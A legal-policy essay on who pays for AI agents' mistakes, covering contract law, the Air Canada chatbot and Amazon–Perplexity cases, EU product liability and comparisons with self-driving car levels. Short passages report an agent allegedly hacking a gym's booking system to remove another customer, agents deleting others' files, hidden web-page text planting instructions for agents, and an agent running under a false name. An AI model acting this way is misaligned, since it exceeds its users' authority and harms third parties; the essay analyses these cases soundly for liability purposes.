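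Under US contract law, if only one side made a serious mistake, that side can usually cancel the contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. If an agent books one seat to Lisbon in June for a wedding in September, the airline has no reason to suspect a mistake. It might have reason to suspect one if the agent bought forty seats for the same passenger. The result depends on how obvious the mistake was to the seller, and an agent can make an obvious mistake just as easily whether or not it asks permission.

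Countries that enact the Model Law can add a similar optional rule, Article 8. Under it, the airline could not rely on the purchase if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The agent's autonomy could affect the first condition in either direction. The more an agent decides for itself, the more easily its user can argue that she could not reasonably have expected the purchase, but a person who lets an unpredictable agent spend money should expect it to make some surprising purchases.

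Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated mistakes in a 2020 dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and a trading firm, B2C2. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake, but the court ruled against it. No human had known about the prices when the programs traded, so the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software. That approach suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. An AI agent may respond differently each time, and its user usually didn't write it, so a court would have to look elsewhere for evidence of what the user knew, perhaps in her instructions. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on whose state of mind should count, but decided to leave this to judges.

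### The airline's chatbot

A company is also responsible for software that deals with the public on its behalf. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page that said nobody could claim after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the refund. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

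The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, since customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

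Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website, even though it composed its own answers.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada made the decision easier by claiming that its contract terms protected it without producing them. Another company might do better with a clear disclaimer. The chatbot only gave Moffatt information. If it had sold him a reduced ticket, the airline would have had an even weaker defense, because under the rules on automated contracts the sale would have counted as the airline's.

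The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the company in a rather similar case. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the software could not make a binding promise, that its promise did not count as the company's, and that the company had taken reasonable care. The outcomes may differ more because of what the users could reasonably rely on than because one case was in China. People can expect an airline to know its own refund policy, but few would expect the developer of a general chatbot to pay users when its answers are wrong.

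### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

An agent's developer may face a claim from the company whose website the agent visits. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

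According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district judge ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to stop its AI Assistant from accessing Amazon's website. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. The court held in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who enters a computer without permission, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. The judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's own servers only exchange messages with the user's browser.

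Amazon relied on the agent's autonomy, arguing that the Assistant does far more than an ordinary browser such as Safari and that its actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct them. The court did not accept this argument on the evidence it had. It also noted that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary order, so Amazon could still win the case. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as entering the website itself. An agent that needs fewer instructions from its user may take more of them from its developer's servers, so greater autonomy could eventually make the developer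 more likely to count as entering the website.

Under the decision, users are unlikely to be committing a crime by shopping with an agent, but they would be the ones breaking the site's terms, because they are the ones visiting it. The court pointed out that Amazon can still regulate access through its contracts with customers. The reasoning also depends on a user having chosen to visit the website, and no user did so in Anthropic's hacking tests.

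### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

The law of agency already governs people who act on behalf of others. If the traveller had asked a human travel agent to book her flight, any ticket he bought within his authority would have bound her, but a ticket outside it would have bound her only if she had led the airline to believe he was allowed to buy it, or if she accepted it afterwards. He would have owed her loyalty, reasonable care and obedience to her instructions. If he had exceeded his authority, he might have had to compensate the airline himself. Employers must also pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong.

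Software can fill only part of a legal agent's role. It can search for fares and buy tickets, but it can't agree to owe anyone loyalty, and nobody can sue it or collect money from it. In its 2006 restatement of agency law, the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges and lawyers, therefore classed computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This rule is simple but hard on users. A principal can sometimes refuse a deal that a human agent had no authority to make, but a user can't refuse a program's deal on that ground, because a tool has no authority in the first place.

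Some scholars would apply parts of agency law anyway. In 2011 Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed that an artificial agent's user should be able to rely on the limits of its authority. If an airline should have realised the agent was exceeding those limits, it could not enforce the sale, much as under UNCITRAL's Article 8. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI programs have no intentions, courts should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards, such as reasonable care. Noam Kolt thinks agency law identifies the right problems, including agents who know more than their principals and have discretion over how to act. He doubts the usual solutions will work, because a company can't motivate software with a bonus and people can't easily monitor something that works so fast.

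The rule on employers seems the best one to borrow when a company uses an agent to serve its customers. If an airline replaces a booking clerk with software, a mistake by the software should not leave customers worse off than the same mistake by the clerk. The rule fits less well when consumers use agents themselves, because an employer chooses, trains and can dismiss its staff, but a traveller can't inspect or retrain the agent she uses.

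Applying agency law to AI agents would also make their autonomy matter more. A person who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness, because the contractor decides how to do the work. By analogy, a user who sets only the goal might be less liable than one who directs each step, and the developer might be more liable. This is still an argument by scholars, whereas the American and UN rules on automated contracts and the *Perplexity* decision treat the agent as a tool.

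### Carelessness and the autonomy defence

The ticket for the wrong month costs only the user money, but an agent can also harm someone who never chose to use it. For example, if a man asks an agent to tidy a folder he shares with a friend, and it deletes the only copies of the friend's family photographs, the friend could sue the man, the deployer or the developer for negligence.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as a bill called AB 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker Botts, the law has applied since 1 January 2026. The rule is the same for a simple chatbot as for an agent that works alone for a week.

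The ban was mainly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. It cited *Moffatt* as an attempt, quoting a press report in which Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity. That phrase was the tribunal's description of the airline's argument, so the case is weaker evidence of an attempt than it appears.

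TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, or other people's fault. The final law expressly allows all of this evidence. Victims still have to prove their case, and one of the bill's supporters told the committee that the bill would not make this easier.

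Autonomy can therefore still affect the outcome, because a developer that cannot argue that its agent acted alone may argue, often on the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The developer may also blame the user for approving the deletion. The law stops defendants from blaming the machine but not from blaming each other, so a user can still become a moral crumple zone.

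What counts as reasonable care also changes as an agent does more by itself. If the man approved the deletion, a court would look at the prompt he saw. If he switched the prompts off, it would ask whether that was sensible. A developer whose agent deletes files without asking might reasonably have to provide backups. A court can consider all this without assigning the agent an autonomy level.

### Europe's new product liability rules

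In the European Union, the friend may soon have a claim without proving that anyone was careless. Under *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, and the rules now expressly cover software and AI, as Inside Privacy explains. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that manufacturers include companies that sell an agent under their own brand, so a travel site could be liable for an agent that another company built.

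All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that, following a correction to the original text, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. By June, only about a third of the countries had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some may well be late. Victims in those countries could have trouble suing companies under the directive, because a directive does not normally create obligations for private companies until national law implements it.

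Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court may consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. The directive's introductory text adds that manufacturers who design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. So a high degree of autonomy neither exempts a developer from liability nor makes an agent defective by itself.

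The directive's main gap for agents is that it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

| What the agent does | Is the loss of a kind the directive covers? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a friend's family photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because it is professional data |
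| Buys a ticket for the wrong month | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Gives dangerous advice that injures someone | Yes |

When the directive covers a case, the victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though the directive makes this easier to prove in technically complex cases. If the directive doesn't cover the case, the victim can still use national rules on contracts or fault, which the European Union left in place. This gap in coverage matters because today's agents mostly handle money, messages and office files, so their mistakes are more likely to cost people money than to injure them.

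In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, how recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate. By late October, lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The product liability rules already cover exploding chargers, but not an agent that spends someone's savings on the wrong thing.

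### Terms that leave the loss with the user

Where the law does not settle who pays for an AI agent's mistake, the company's terms of use may. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Under such a term, a client may have to pay for a mistake they could not have noticed. The term also gives the bank less reason to prevent mistakes, although the bank can learn far more than a client can about how often they happen.

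The law limits what a company can put in its terms. A company can't exclude its liability under the European directive for injuries and the other losses the directive covers. European consumer law also lets courts disregard unfair terms, and in the United States the parties can't contract out of the 1999 Act's protection for people who make errors on websites. Business customers generally have to negotiate their own protection. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for them in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved the terms. In 2025, the institute adopted model rules for consumers who buy things through digital assistants.

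A contract term that puts all losses on the user applies whether the agent asks before each payment or never asks. Under the British scheme for self-driving cars, by contrast, the insurer pays first. Someone whose agent buys the wrong ticket has no such insurer by default, and suing to recover 200 euros would rarely be worth the trouble.

Singapore's government has issued guidance instead of a liability rule. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. Under the framework, organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. They should limit which tools and data an agent can reach, and require human approval for risky steps, such as irreversible ones. The framework also advises them to check whether their human oversight works, because people may approve steps too readily.

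The framework explicitly treats autonomy as one factor in assessing an agent's risk, along with the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can undo what it does. But the framework is guidance on how careful organisations should be, and does not give customers a right to compensation. A Singaporean court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. An agent's autonomy would then affect the result through the ordinary law of negligence.

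## Where AI agents match self-driving cars and where they do not

Existing law usually makes users bear the losses from an AI agent's mistakes, and people who think this is unfair often point to self-driving cars. They argue that people should be responsible for what they control, and that higher levels of automation shift control from the user to the system, and so to the company that supplies it. They conclude that as agents become more autonomous, responsibility for their mistakes should move from users to suppliers.

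Interface makes a version of this argument about compensation. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), which proposes levels for agents that analyse data, relies more heavily on the car analogy. It credits J3016 with "explicitly allocating responsibility between human and machine" and with helping people to assess liability. But J3016 allocates only tasks, so a separate argument is needed to connect tasks to liability.

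### Does responsibility follow control?

It is unfair to blame people for something they could not have prevented, so control matters a great deal for blame and punishment. It matters less for compensation. A British insurer pays for crashes it could not have prevented, and the keeper of a German car can owe compensation for a crash that happened while they were asleep at home. People can also be responsible for giving control away, for example by lending their car to a friend they know can't drive.

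The claim that control passes to the system is harder to assess, because "control" covers several powers. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes carrying out a decision from having the authority to change how it is made. The paper is about software that rewrites its own code, but the distinction also applies to an AI agent that books travel. An agent that books without asking carries out every step, but its user can still lower the budget, rule out an airline or cancel the card. The user keeps much of the authority, just as a robotaxi passenger can change the destination without driving.

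At a higher autonomy level, a user has less control over the agent's individual clicks, but she is still responsible for the limits she sets. If she gives the agent a card with a 10,000-euro limit to buy a 200-euro ticket, she makes an expensive mistake possible at any autonomy level.

A company doesn't always gain the control that users lose, either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the view that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system. A developer may be unable to predict what its model will do on a particular website. British law avoids this problem by making one company responsible for each car before anything goes wrong, which gives that company a strong reason to improve its control over the car. If liability instead depended on how much control a developer already had, it could reduce its liability by understanding its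 own agent less.

The argument from control works best when applied to one mistake at a time, by asking who could most easily have prevented it rather than relying on the agent's overall autonomy level.

### Booking a trip as a drive

Suppose the guest at Anna's wedding asks the agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel near the church.

Much of a travel-booking agent's work resembles the dynamic driving task. Typing names into boxes and clicking buttons is like steering, and deciding whether to take a fare now or keep looking is like deciding whether to overtake. The agent also has to notice events, such as a price that rises between the search and the checkout. Unlike the dynamic driving task, its work also includes strategic choices, such as the date and the hotel.

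The agent's operational design domain would be the sites, payment methods, amounts and kinds of trip that its supplier designed it to handle. SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them. A travel site could enforce such limits by capping the card at 500 euros and having the agent decline trips with more than one destination.

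A message that the agent is stuck resembles a takeover request more than an approval prompt does. *Driving Automation Definitions* usefully distinguishes trips on which people must drive, if prompted, "to maintain safety" from trips on which they must drive, if prompted, to reach their destination. A user who ignores the agent's request for a hotel loyalty number only delays her booking, but ignoring a report that the airline may have charged her twice could cost her 180 euros. A company that displays both messages in the same kind of pop-up makes the urgent one easy to miss.

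Fallback is the hardest part to get right. A car parked on the shoulder is usually about as safe an hour later, but a half-finished booking can get worse while nobody touches it. Suppose the agent has bought a non-refundable flight for 180 euros when the hotel's website rejects the card, and the user doesn't answer its messages. If it had stopped before paying for anything, she would have lost only time. If it stops now, she has a flight but nowhere to stay, and rooms in the area are selling out.

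Stopping halfway through a task is therefore often not a minimal risk condition for an agent. The comparison with cars still works, because stopping at once isn't always the best response for a car either. Under J3016, the right condition depends on the state of the car and its surroundings, and a damaged car may drive slowly to the shoulder. Similarly, an agent could finish the job cautiously by reserving a room with free cancellation.

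The agent could also make the bookings in a safer order. Suppose it first reserves a 240-euro room that the user can cancel for free until a week before the wedding, and then buys the flight. If the flight purchase fails, she owes nothing as long as someone cancels the room by the deadline, and 240 euros otherwise. A minimal risk condition for an agent may therefore last only for a limited time, and a company that promised Level 4 fallback would need an agent that cancels the room by itself if the user doesn't reply before then.

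| Part of driving | Equivalent in the Lisbon booking | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic driving task | Searching, comparing, filling in forms and paying | Partly, because the agent also makes strategic choices |
| Operational design domain | Permitted sites, payments and kinds of trip | Well for money and tools, less well for how the agent uses them |
| Takeover request | A message that the agent can't safely continue alone | Well, but most approval prompts do a different job |
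| Fallback | Finishing, cancelling or handing over a partial booking | Well |
| Minimal risk condition | The state that costs least if nobody responds | Well before payment, and afterwards only until a deadline |

*Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares how people relate to automated vehicles and to AI agents, notes that designers currently make automated vehicles drive defensively. When in doubt, a car can usually slow down. The cautious choice is less obvious for an AI agent booking travel, which may lose a cheap fare by waiting or waste the user's money by going ahead.

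### Instructions and permissions

An AI agent's user can cause a bad booking by giving poor instructions, whereas a self-driving car's passenger can hardly cause a crash by choosing a destination. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that even detailed instructions leave something to interpret. Interface asks whether the user should have written more carefully or the developer should have built an agent that handles ambiguity better.

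The best reply is that courts can often tell whether the user gave the wrong instruction or the agent misunderstood the right one. A taxi passenger should pay for the ride if he gave the wrong street, but not if the driver misheard him. If a wedding guest's email contains one wedding and one engagement party, and her agent picks the party, the mistake is the agent's. If she has two friends called Anna who are both getting married, her instruction was ambiguous, but the agent could still have asked which Anna she meant. Asking takes a few seconds, and an agent can usually wait safely for the answer before it pays, so its supplier has less excuse for a wrong guess than a carmaker does.

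An agent's domain is also much more open than a car's. Carmakers can map roads, but an agent with a web browser can reach almost any site. Limited permissions could still serve as a domain. Similarly, even a very capable aircraft needs clearance before it takes off. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, the aviation researcher says that nobody clears an aircraft by telling it, "Hey, go do whatever you want".

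Permissions can cap spending and block dangerous tools, but they can't easily stop an agent from using bad methods. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian man who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His agent allegedly got him one by breaking into the booking system and removing another customer. Any sensible list of permitted sites would have included the gym's, because the agent needed it to book the class.

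A user's permission may not be enough for an AI agent to act on a website, since a site such as Amazon can restrict agents through its terms. Public roads are normally open to any lawful car, but a website can change its terms overnight, so an agent's operating domain may shrink even if its user and supplier change nothing.

### Many companies and some strangers

The model behind the Lisbon booking may come from one company, the browser tool from another and the travel service from a third. *Acting with AI* describes agents such as OpenClaw that start on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send messages through several apps. A mistake may start in an old memory and pass through three services before anyone notices it. Interface adds that the companies at the end of such a chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little bargaining power in contracts with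 larger suppliers.

Cars also contain parts and software from many companies, but British law still makes a single entity answer for each authorised car. Legislators could require the deployer that takes the user's instructions to answer for the agent first, and let it recover money from the developer. The user would then know whom to contact. This would be hard on a small travel site that can't inspect the model it uses, so the site would need a right to see the relevant records as well as a right to recover money.

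Outsiders can also plant instructions in what an agent reads. A hotel's page might contain hidden text telling agents to pick the most expensive room. A vandal can cover a road sign, but that doesn't normally give the car a new destination. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) argues that agents become open to more kinds of attack as they keep memories, make plans and use tools. It proposes six levels of agency for AI inside vehicles, independent of the SAE levels because a car at any SAE level could contain a simple or a sophisticated agent.

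This difference from cars strengthens the case for moving liability away from the user, who can't see the hidden text and couldn't fix the weakness if she did. The supplier isn't the wrongdoer either, but it can test the agent against such tricks and limit what it does after reading an untrusted page. The British rule on tampering is a reasonable model, because the user loses immunity only if she interfered with the car or knew that someone else had.

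Interface acknowledges that cars put lives at direct risk and most agents do not. A crash often injures a stranger who never agreed to the automation, whereas the wrong ticket mainly costs the person who chose to use the agent. This weakens the case for automatic compensation, though it doesn't mean the user could have prevented the mistake. Agents can also harm strangers, such as the customer who lost a place in the fitness class. And if 10,000 users each lose 50 euros to the same defect, few will sue, and the supplier may have little reason to fix it.

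### Changing modes in one session

Within ten minutes, the wedding guest might approve the flight, let the agent choose the hotel, and take over the browser to type in her passport number. J3016 allows for such frequent changes because it assigns a level to the feature in use. An agent's supplier could similarly log who was making each decision.

Handing the work back to the user raises a harder problem, because the agent may already have entered the wrong month on the form. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose that for part of the takeover period, courts should not be allowed to find the human driver partly at fault. A protected period based on time would not suit an AI agent, because its user may look at the form for an hour without a reason to question the month. It would be fairer to protect the user from blame for mistakes the agent made before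 the handover, unless the screen displayed them clearly.

### Official approval and insurance

Britain will free users from responsibility for the driving only after a minister has accepted that the car can drive itself safely. That approval gives users a good reason to stop watching the road. No authority approves AI agents in this way, so someone who stops checking an agent is relying on the supplier's word. Users therefore have reason to choose carefully, as Interface argues, but suppliers should also be held to their word. A company that sells an agent as safe to leave alone should not be able to argue later that the user was careless to do so.

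Koopman and Widen suggest a way to assign liability that doesn't depend on official approval. A court would treat the driving software as a "Computer Driver" and ask whether it drove as carefully as an attentive, unimpaired human would have. In *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), Koopman argues that product liability should not be the only remedy for everyday mishaps, because victims would then have to prove a defect after each one.

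For the Lisbon ticket, the test would be whether a careful human travel agent would have mistaken an engagement party for a wedding. That is easier to decide than whether the AI agent was at Level 3 or Level 4. Kolt suggests that agency law would support a higher standard for AI agents built for a particular field, so the travel site's agent would face a stricter test than a general assistant. The test works less well for tasks that no human does, such as checking 4,000 fares in a minute.

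Insurance solves a different problem, which is that a victim with a good claim may still never get paid. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that liability for most car collisions in the United States depends on whether a driver was negligent, and that AI may change which legal rule applies. If an insurer pays first, the victim doesn't have to work out which rule applies or whether a driver was negligent. Interface proposes similar insurance for agents.

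Insurance against an agent's mistakes might be cheap for travel bookings. If one booking in 400 went wrong and the average loss were 200 euros, claims would cost 50 cents per booking. However, nobody outside the companies knows the real failure rate, and insurers would struggle to tell a mistake from a change of mind. A crash leaves a damaged car, but a traveller who no longer wants to go to Lisbon can claim that the agent misunderstood her, and her ticket will look the same either way. Insurers could ask for the log of her instructions. They might also refuse to cover anything she had approved, which would leave her paying for mistakes that a poor approval prompt had hidden.

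The two conditions therefore matter for different parts of the shift. Telling users that they need not check is hard to justify without approval or strong evidence of safety. If there is no insurance and the supplier cannot afford to pay, moving liability may only change which company the victim pursues for compensation.

### Would users become careless?

Interface worries that users will be careless if somebody else pays, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the fitness class example, if the man would never have to pay for what his agent did, he could tell it to get him a place by any means, and another customer would lose out.

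The objection is weaker when the user herself suffers the loss. A refund for the wrong ticket won't get her to the wedding, so she still has a reason to check the date. Insurers commonly deal with moral hazard by making the customer bear part of each loss, and an agent's user might similarly bear the first 20 euros. British law keeps some duties on the user-in-charge, who must stay awake and fit to drive. An agent's user could be required to set a sensible spending limit and switch off an agent she knows has misbehaved.

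Suppliers can be careless too if they expect users to take the blame. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman warns that designers can keep a driver in the loop as someone to blame for crashes. In an earlier essay, Koopman imagines a carmaker whose television advertisements show drivers clapping their hands while the car steers. The company should then have data showing that a driver can recover in time if the system fails mid-clap. Similarly, if a travel site advertised booking holidays while its customers slept, but its terms required them to check every detail, it should have evidence that they could catch mistakes in time. Axios argues that liability gives companies an economic reason to find risks before they release a product.

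*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes instead that each capable agent operate through its own company, called an A-corp. The paper argues that people can't monitor their agents perfectly, so holding them personally liable may be unfair and achieve little. A victim could sue the A-corp, but its owners would normally lose only what they had invested. This creates its own moral hazard, since an owner could invest very little and let the agent take large risks. The paper replies that courts can already hold owners personally liable in some cases, and that legislators could add more. Requiring each A-corp to carry insurance would be more dependable, because holding an owner liable doesn't help the victim much if the owner has no money either.

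Moral hazard is a good reason to leave users with some liability, but a weak reason to leave them with all of it. It justifies making users pay for risks they can reduce, such as those created by reckless instructions. But making a user pay for a mistake she could not have seen won't make her more careful.

### Criticism of the levels themselves

Even if agents were much more like cars, the SAE levels might be a poor model to copy. Kim and colleagues review several criticisms of the levels, including those in a 2020 article by Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe. They argued that the levels make more automation look better, and that the levels neglect cooperation between people and machines and the surroundings in which a machine works.

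These criticisms apply at least as well to agents. A traveller and an agent may plan a better trip together than either would alone, and there is no reason to treat their cooperation as a step towards full autonomy. An agent's surroundings also matter. If every airline let agents hold a fare for an hour before paying, users would catch more wrong bookings without any change in the agents' autonomy levels.

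Kim and colleagues recommend describing a system's abilities and domain separately from the human's role. This would help with AI agents, because users with the same role can face very different risks. Two AI travel agents might both ask for approval before paying, but one could have access to 200 euros and the other to a company's whole travel budget.

Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the 1978 scale, criticised Level 3 in particular. They studied the 2016 edition of J3016 and asked what happens if the driver ignores a takeover request. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit if she does, and *c* the cost if the system switches off with nobody driving. The expected value of a system that gives up after a set time is

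*pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If the system instead keeps control until she responds and otherwise tries to reach a safe stop, with benefit *b*, the expected value is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

The second design is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive whenever some drivers fail to respond and a controlled stop is better than an uncontrolled car. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the levels omitted this design, because a Level 3 user performs the fallback and a Level 4 user doesn't have to respond.

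The same calculation is useful for agents, but *c* changes during the task. Before the agent pays for anything, an unanswered question does little harm, so the agent can wait. Once it has bought the flight, the user could lose a hotel room if a question goes unanswered. Suppliers should therefore decide what the agent will do if nobody answers, especially after a payment. A scale that records only whether the agent asks for help leaves out this decision.

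Koopman's more practical criticism is that J3016 lets manufacturers decide whether a Level 2 feature will refuse to run on unsuitable roads. For this reason, Koopman thinks no government should write the levels into safety regulations. Koopman would also add a "Level 2+" for systems that can turn at junctions while a human supervises, and regulate them like Level 3, because drivers struggle to stay alert as such systems improve. An agent that books 500 trips correctly while its user is supposed to check each one poses a similar problem, because the user may stop checking carefully.

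*Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user* (Koopman, 2021) proposes categories based on what the user has to do, for use alongside the engineering levels. These categories are a better starting point for agents than the engineering levels, provided that someone also checks whether people can do what their category requires. Koopman would not call a feature Level 3 if anyone ever blames the driver for what happens while it is engaged. SAE International doesn't define Level 3 that way, but the rule would stop a company from advertising freedom from supervision while still blaming the user when something goes wrong.

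### Employees, autopilots and dogs

Other analogies avoid some of the car's weaknesses. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2021) compares several and prefers the employee, whose employer pays for harm done at work even when the employer is not at fault. The employee analogy fits how people give agents goals in ordinary language and leave them to work out the details. It also suits claims by strangers, because the gym customer would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. However, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. The car comparison carries less of this risk, since few people would accept a carmaker's claim that the car had acted on its own.

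The history of aircraft autopilot suggests that responsibility does not automatically follow control. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilot and cruise control and found that people kept holding humans responsible as machines took over more of the work. In Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), Elish describes how aviation lawsuits continued to focus on the pilot. Legislators who want responsibility to shift with control will probably have to legislate for it, as the British Parliament did.

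The autopilot is also a better analogy for shared work than the levels are. Pritchett criticises designs that treat automation as an independent actor and leave people to watch, and prefers teams in which humans and machines coordinate their roles. This approach suits a programmer who works with a coding agent all day better than it suits the wedding guest, who may book two trips a year and lacks a pilot's years of training and help from air traffic controllers.

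Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, compared self-driving cars to dogs, which are also property that can act independently. They proposed making owners strictly liable, so that an injured stranger would not have to investigate the software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to AI agents. Under that Act, a keeper is strictly liable for harm done by a dangerous species, or by an individual animal that the keeper knew to be dangerous. However, an AI agent may misbehave so rarely and unpredictably that its user cannot know it is dangerous.

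A dog's owner can train it and learn its temper over several years, but an AI agent's supplier can change how the agent behaves overnight with an update. A rule that made the user pay for an agent's accidents would therefore often leave out the company best placed to prevent the next one. The comparison with dog ownership works much better when someone downloads a model, alters it and runs it as an agent on their own computer, where no supplier can correct it.

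Some agents may have no identifiable owner. In an interview with Harvard Gazette (2026), a teacher of the university's course on agentic AI and the law sorts agents by how domesticated and how dangerous they are. If a Pomeranian bites someone, the victim can sue its owner, but nobody is responsible for a wolf. An agent that keeps running on a rented server under a false name would be closer to the wolf. Someone would have to identify its owner before a court could consider how autonomous it was.
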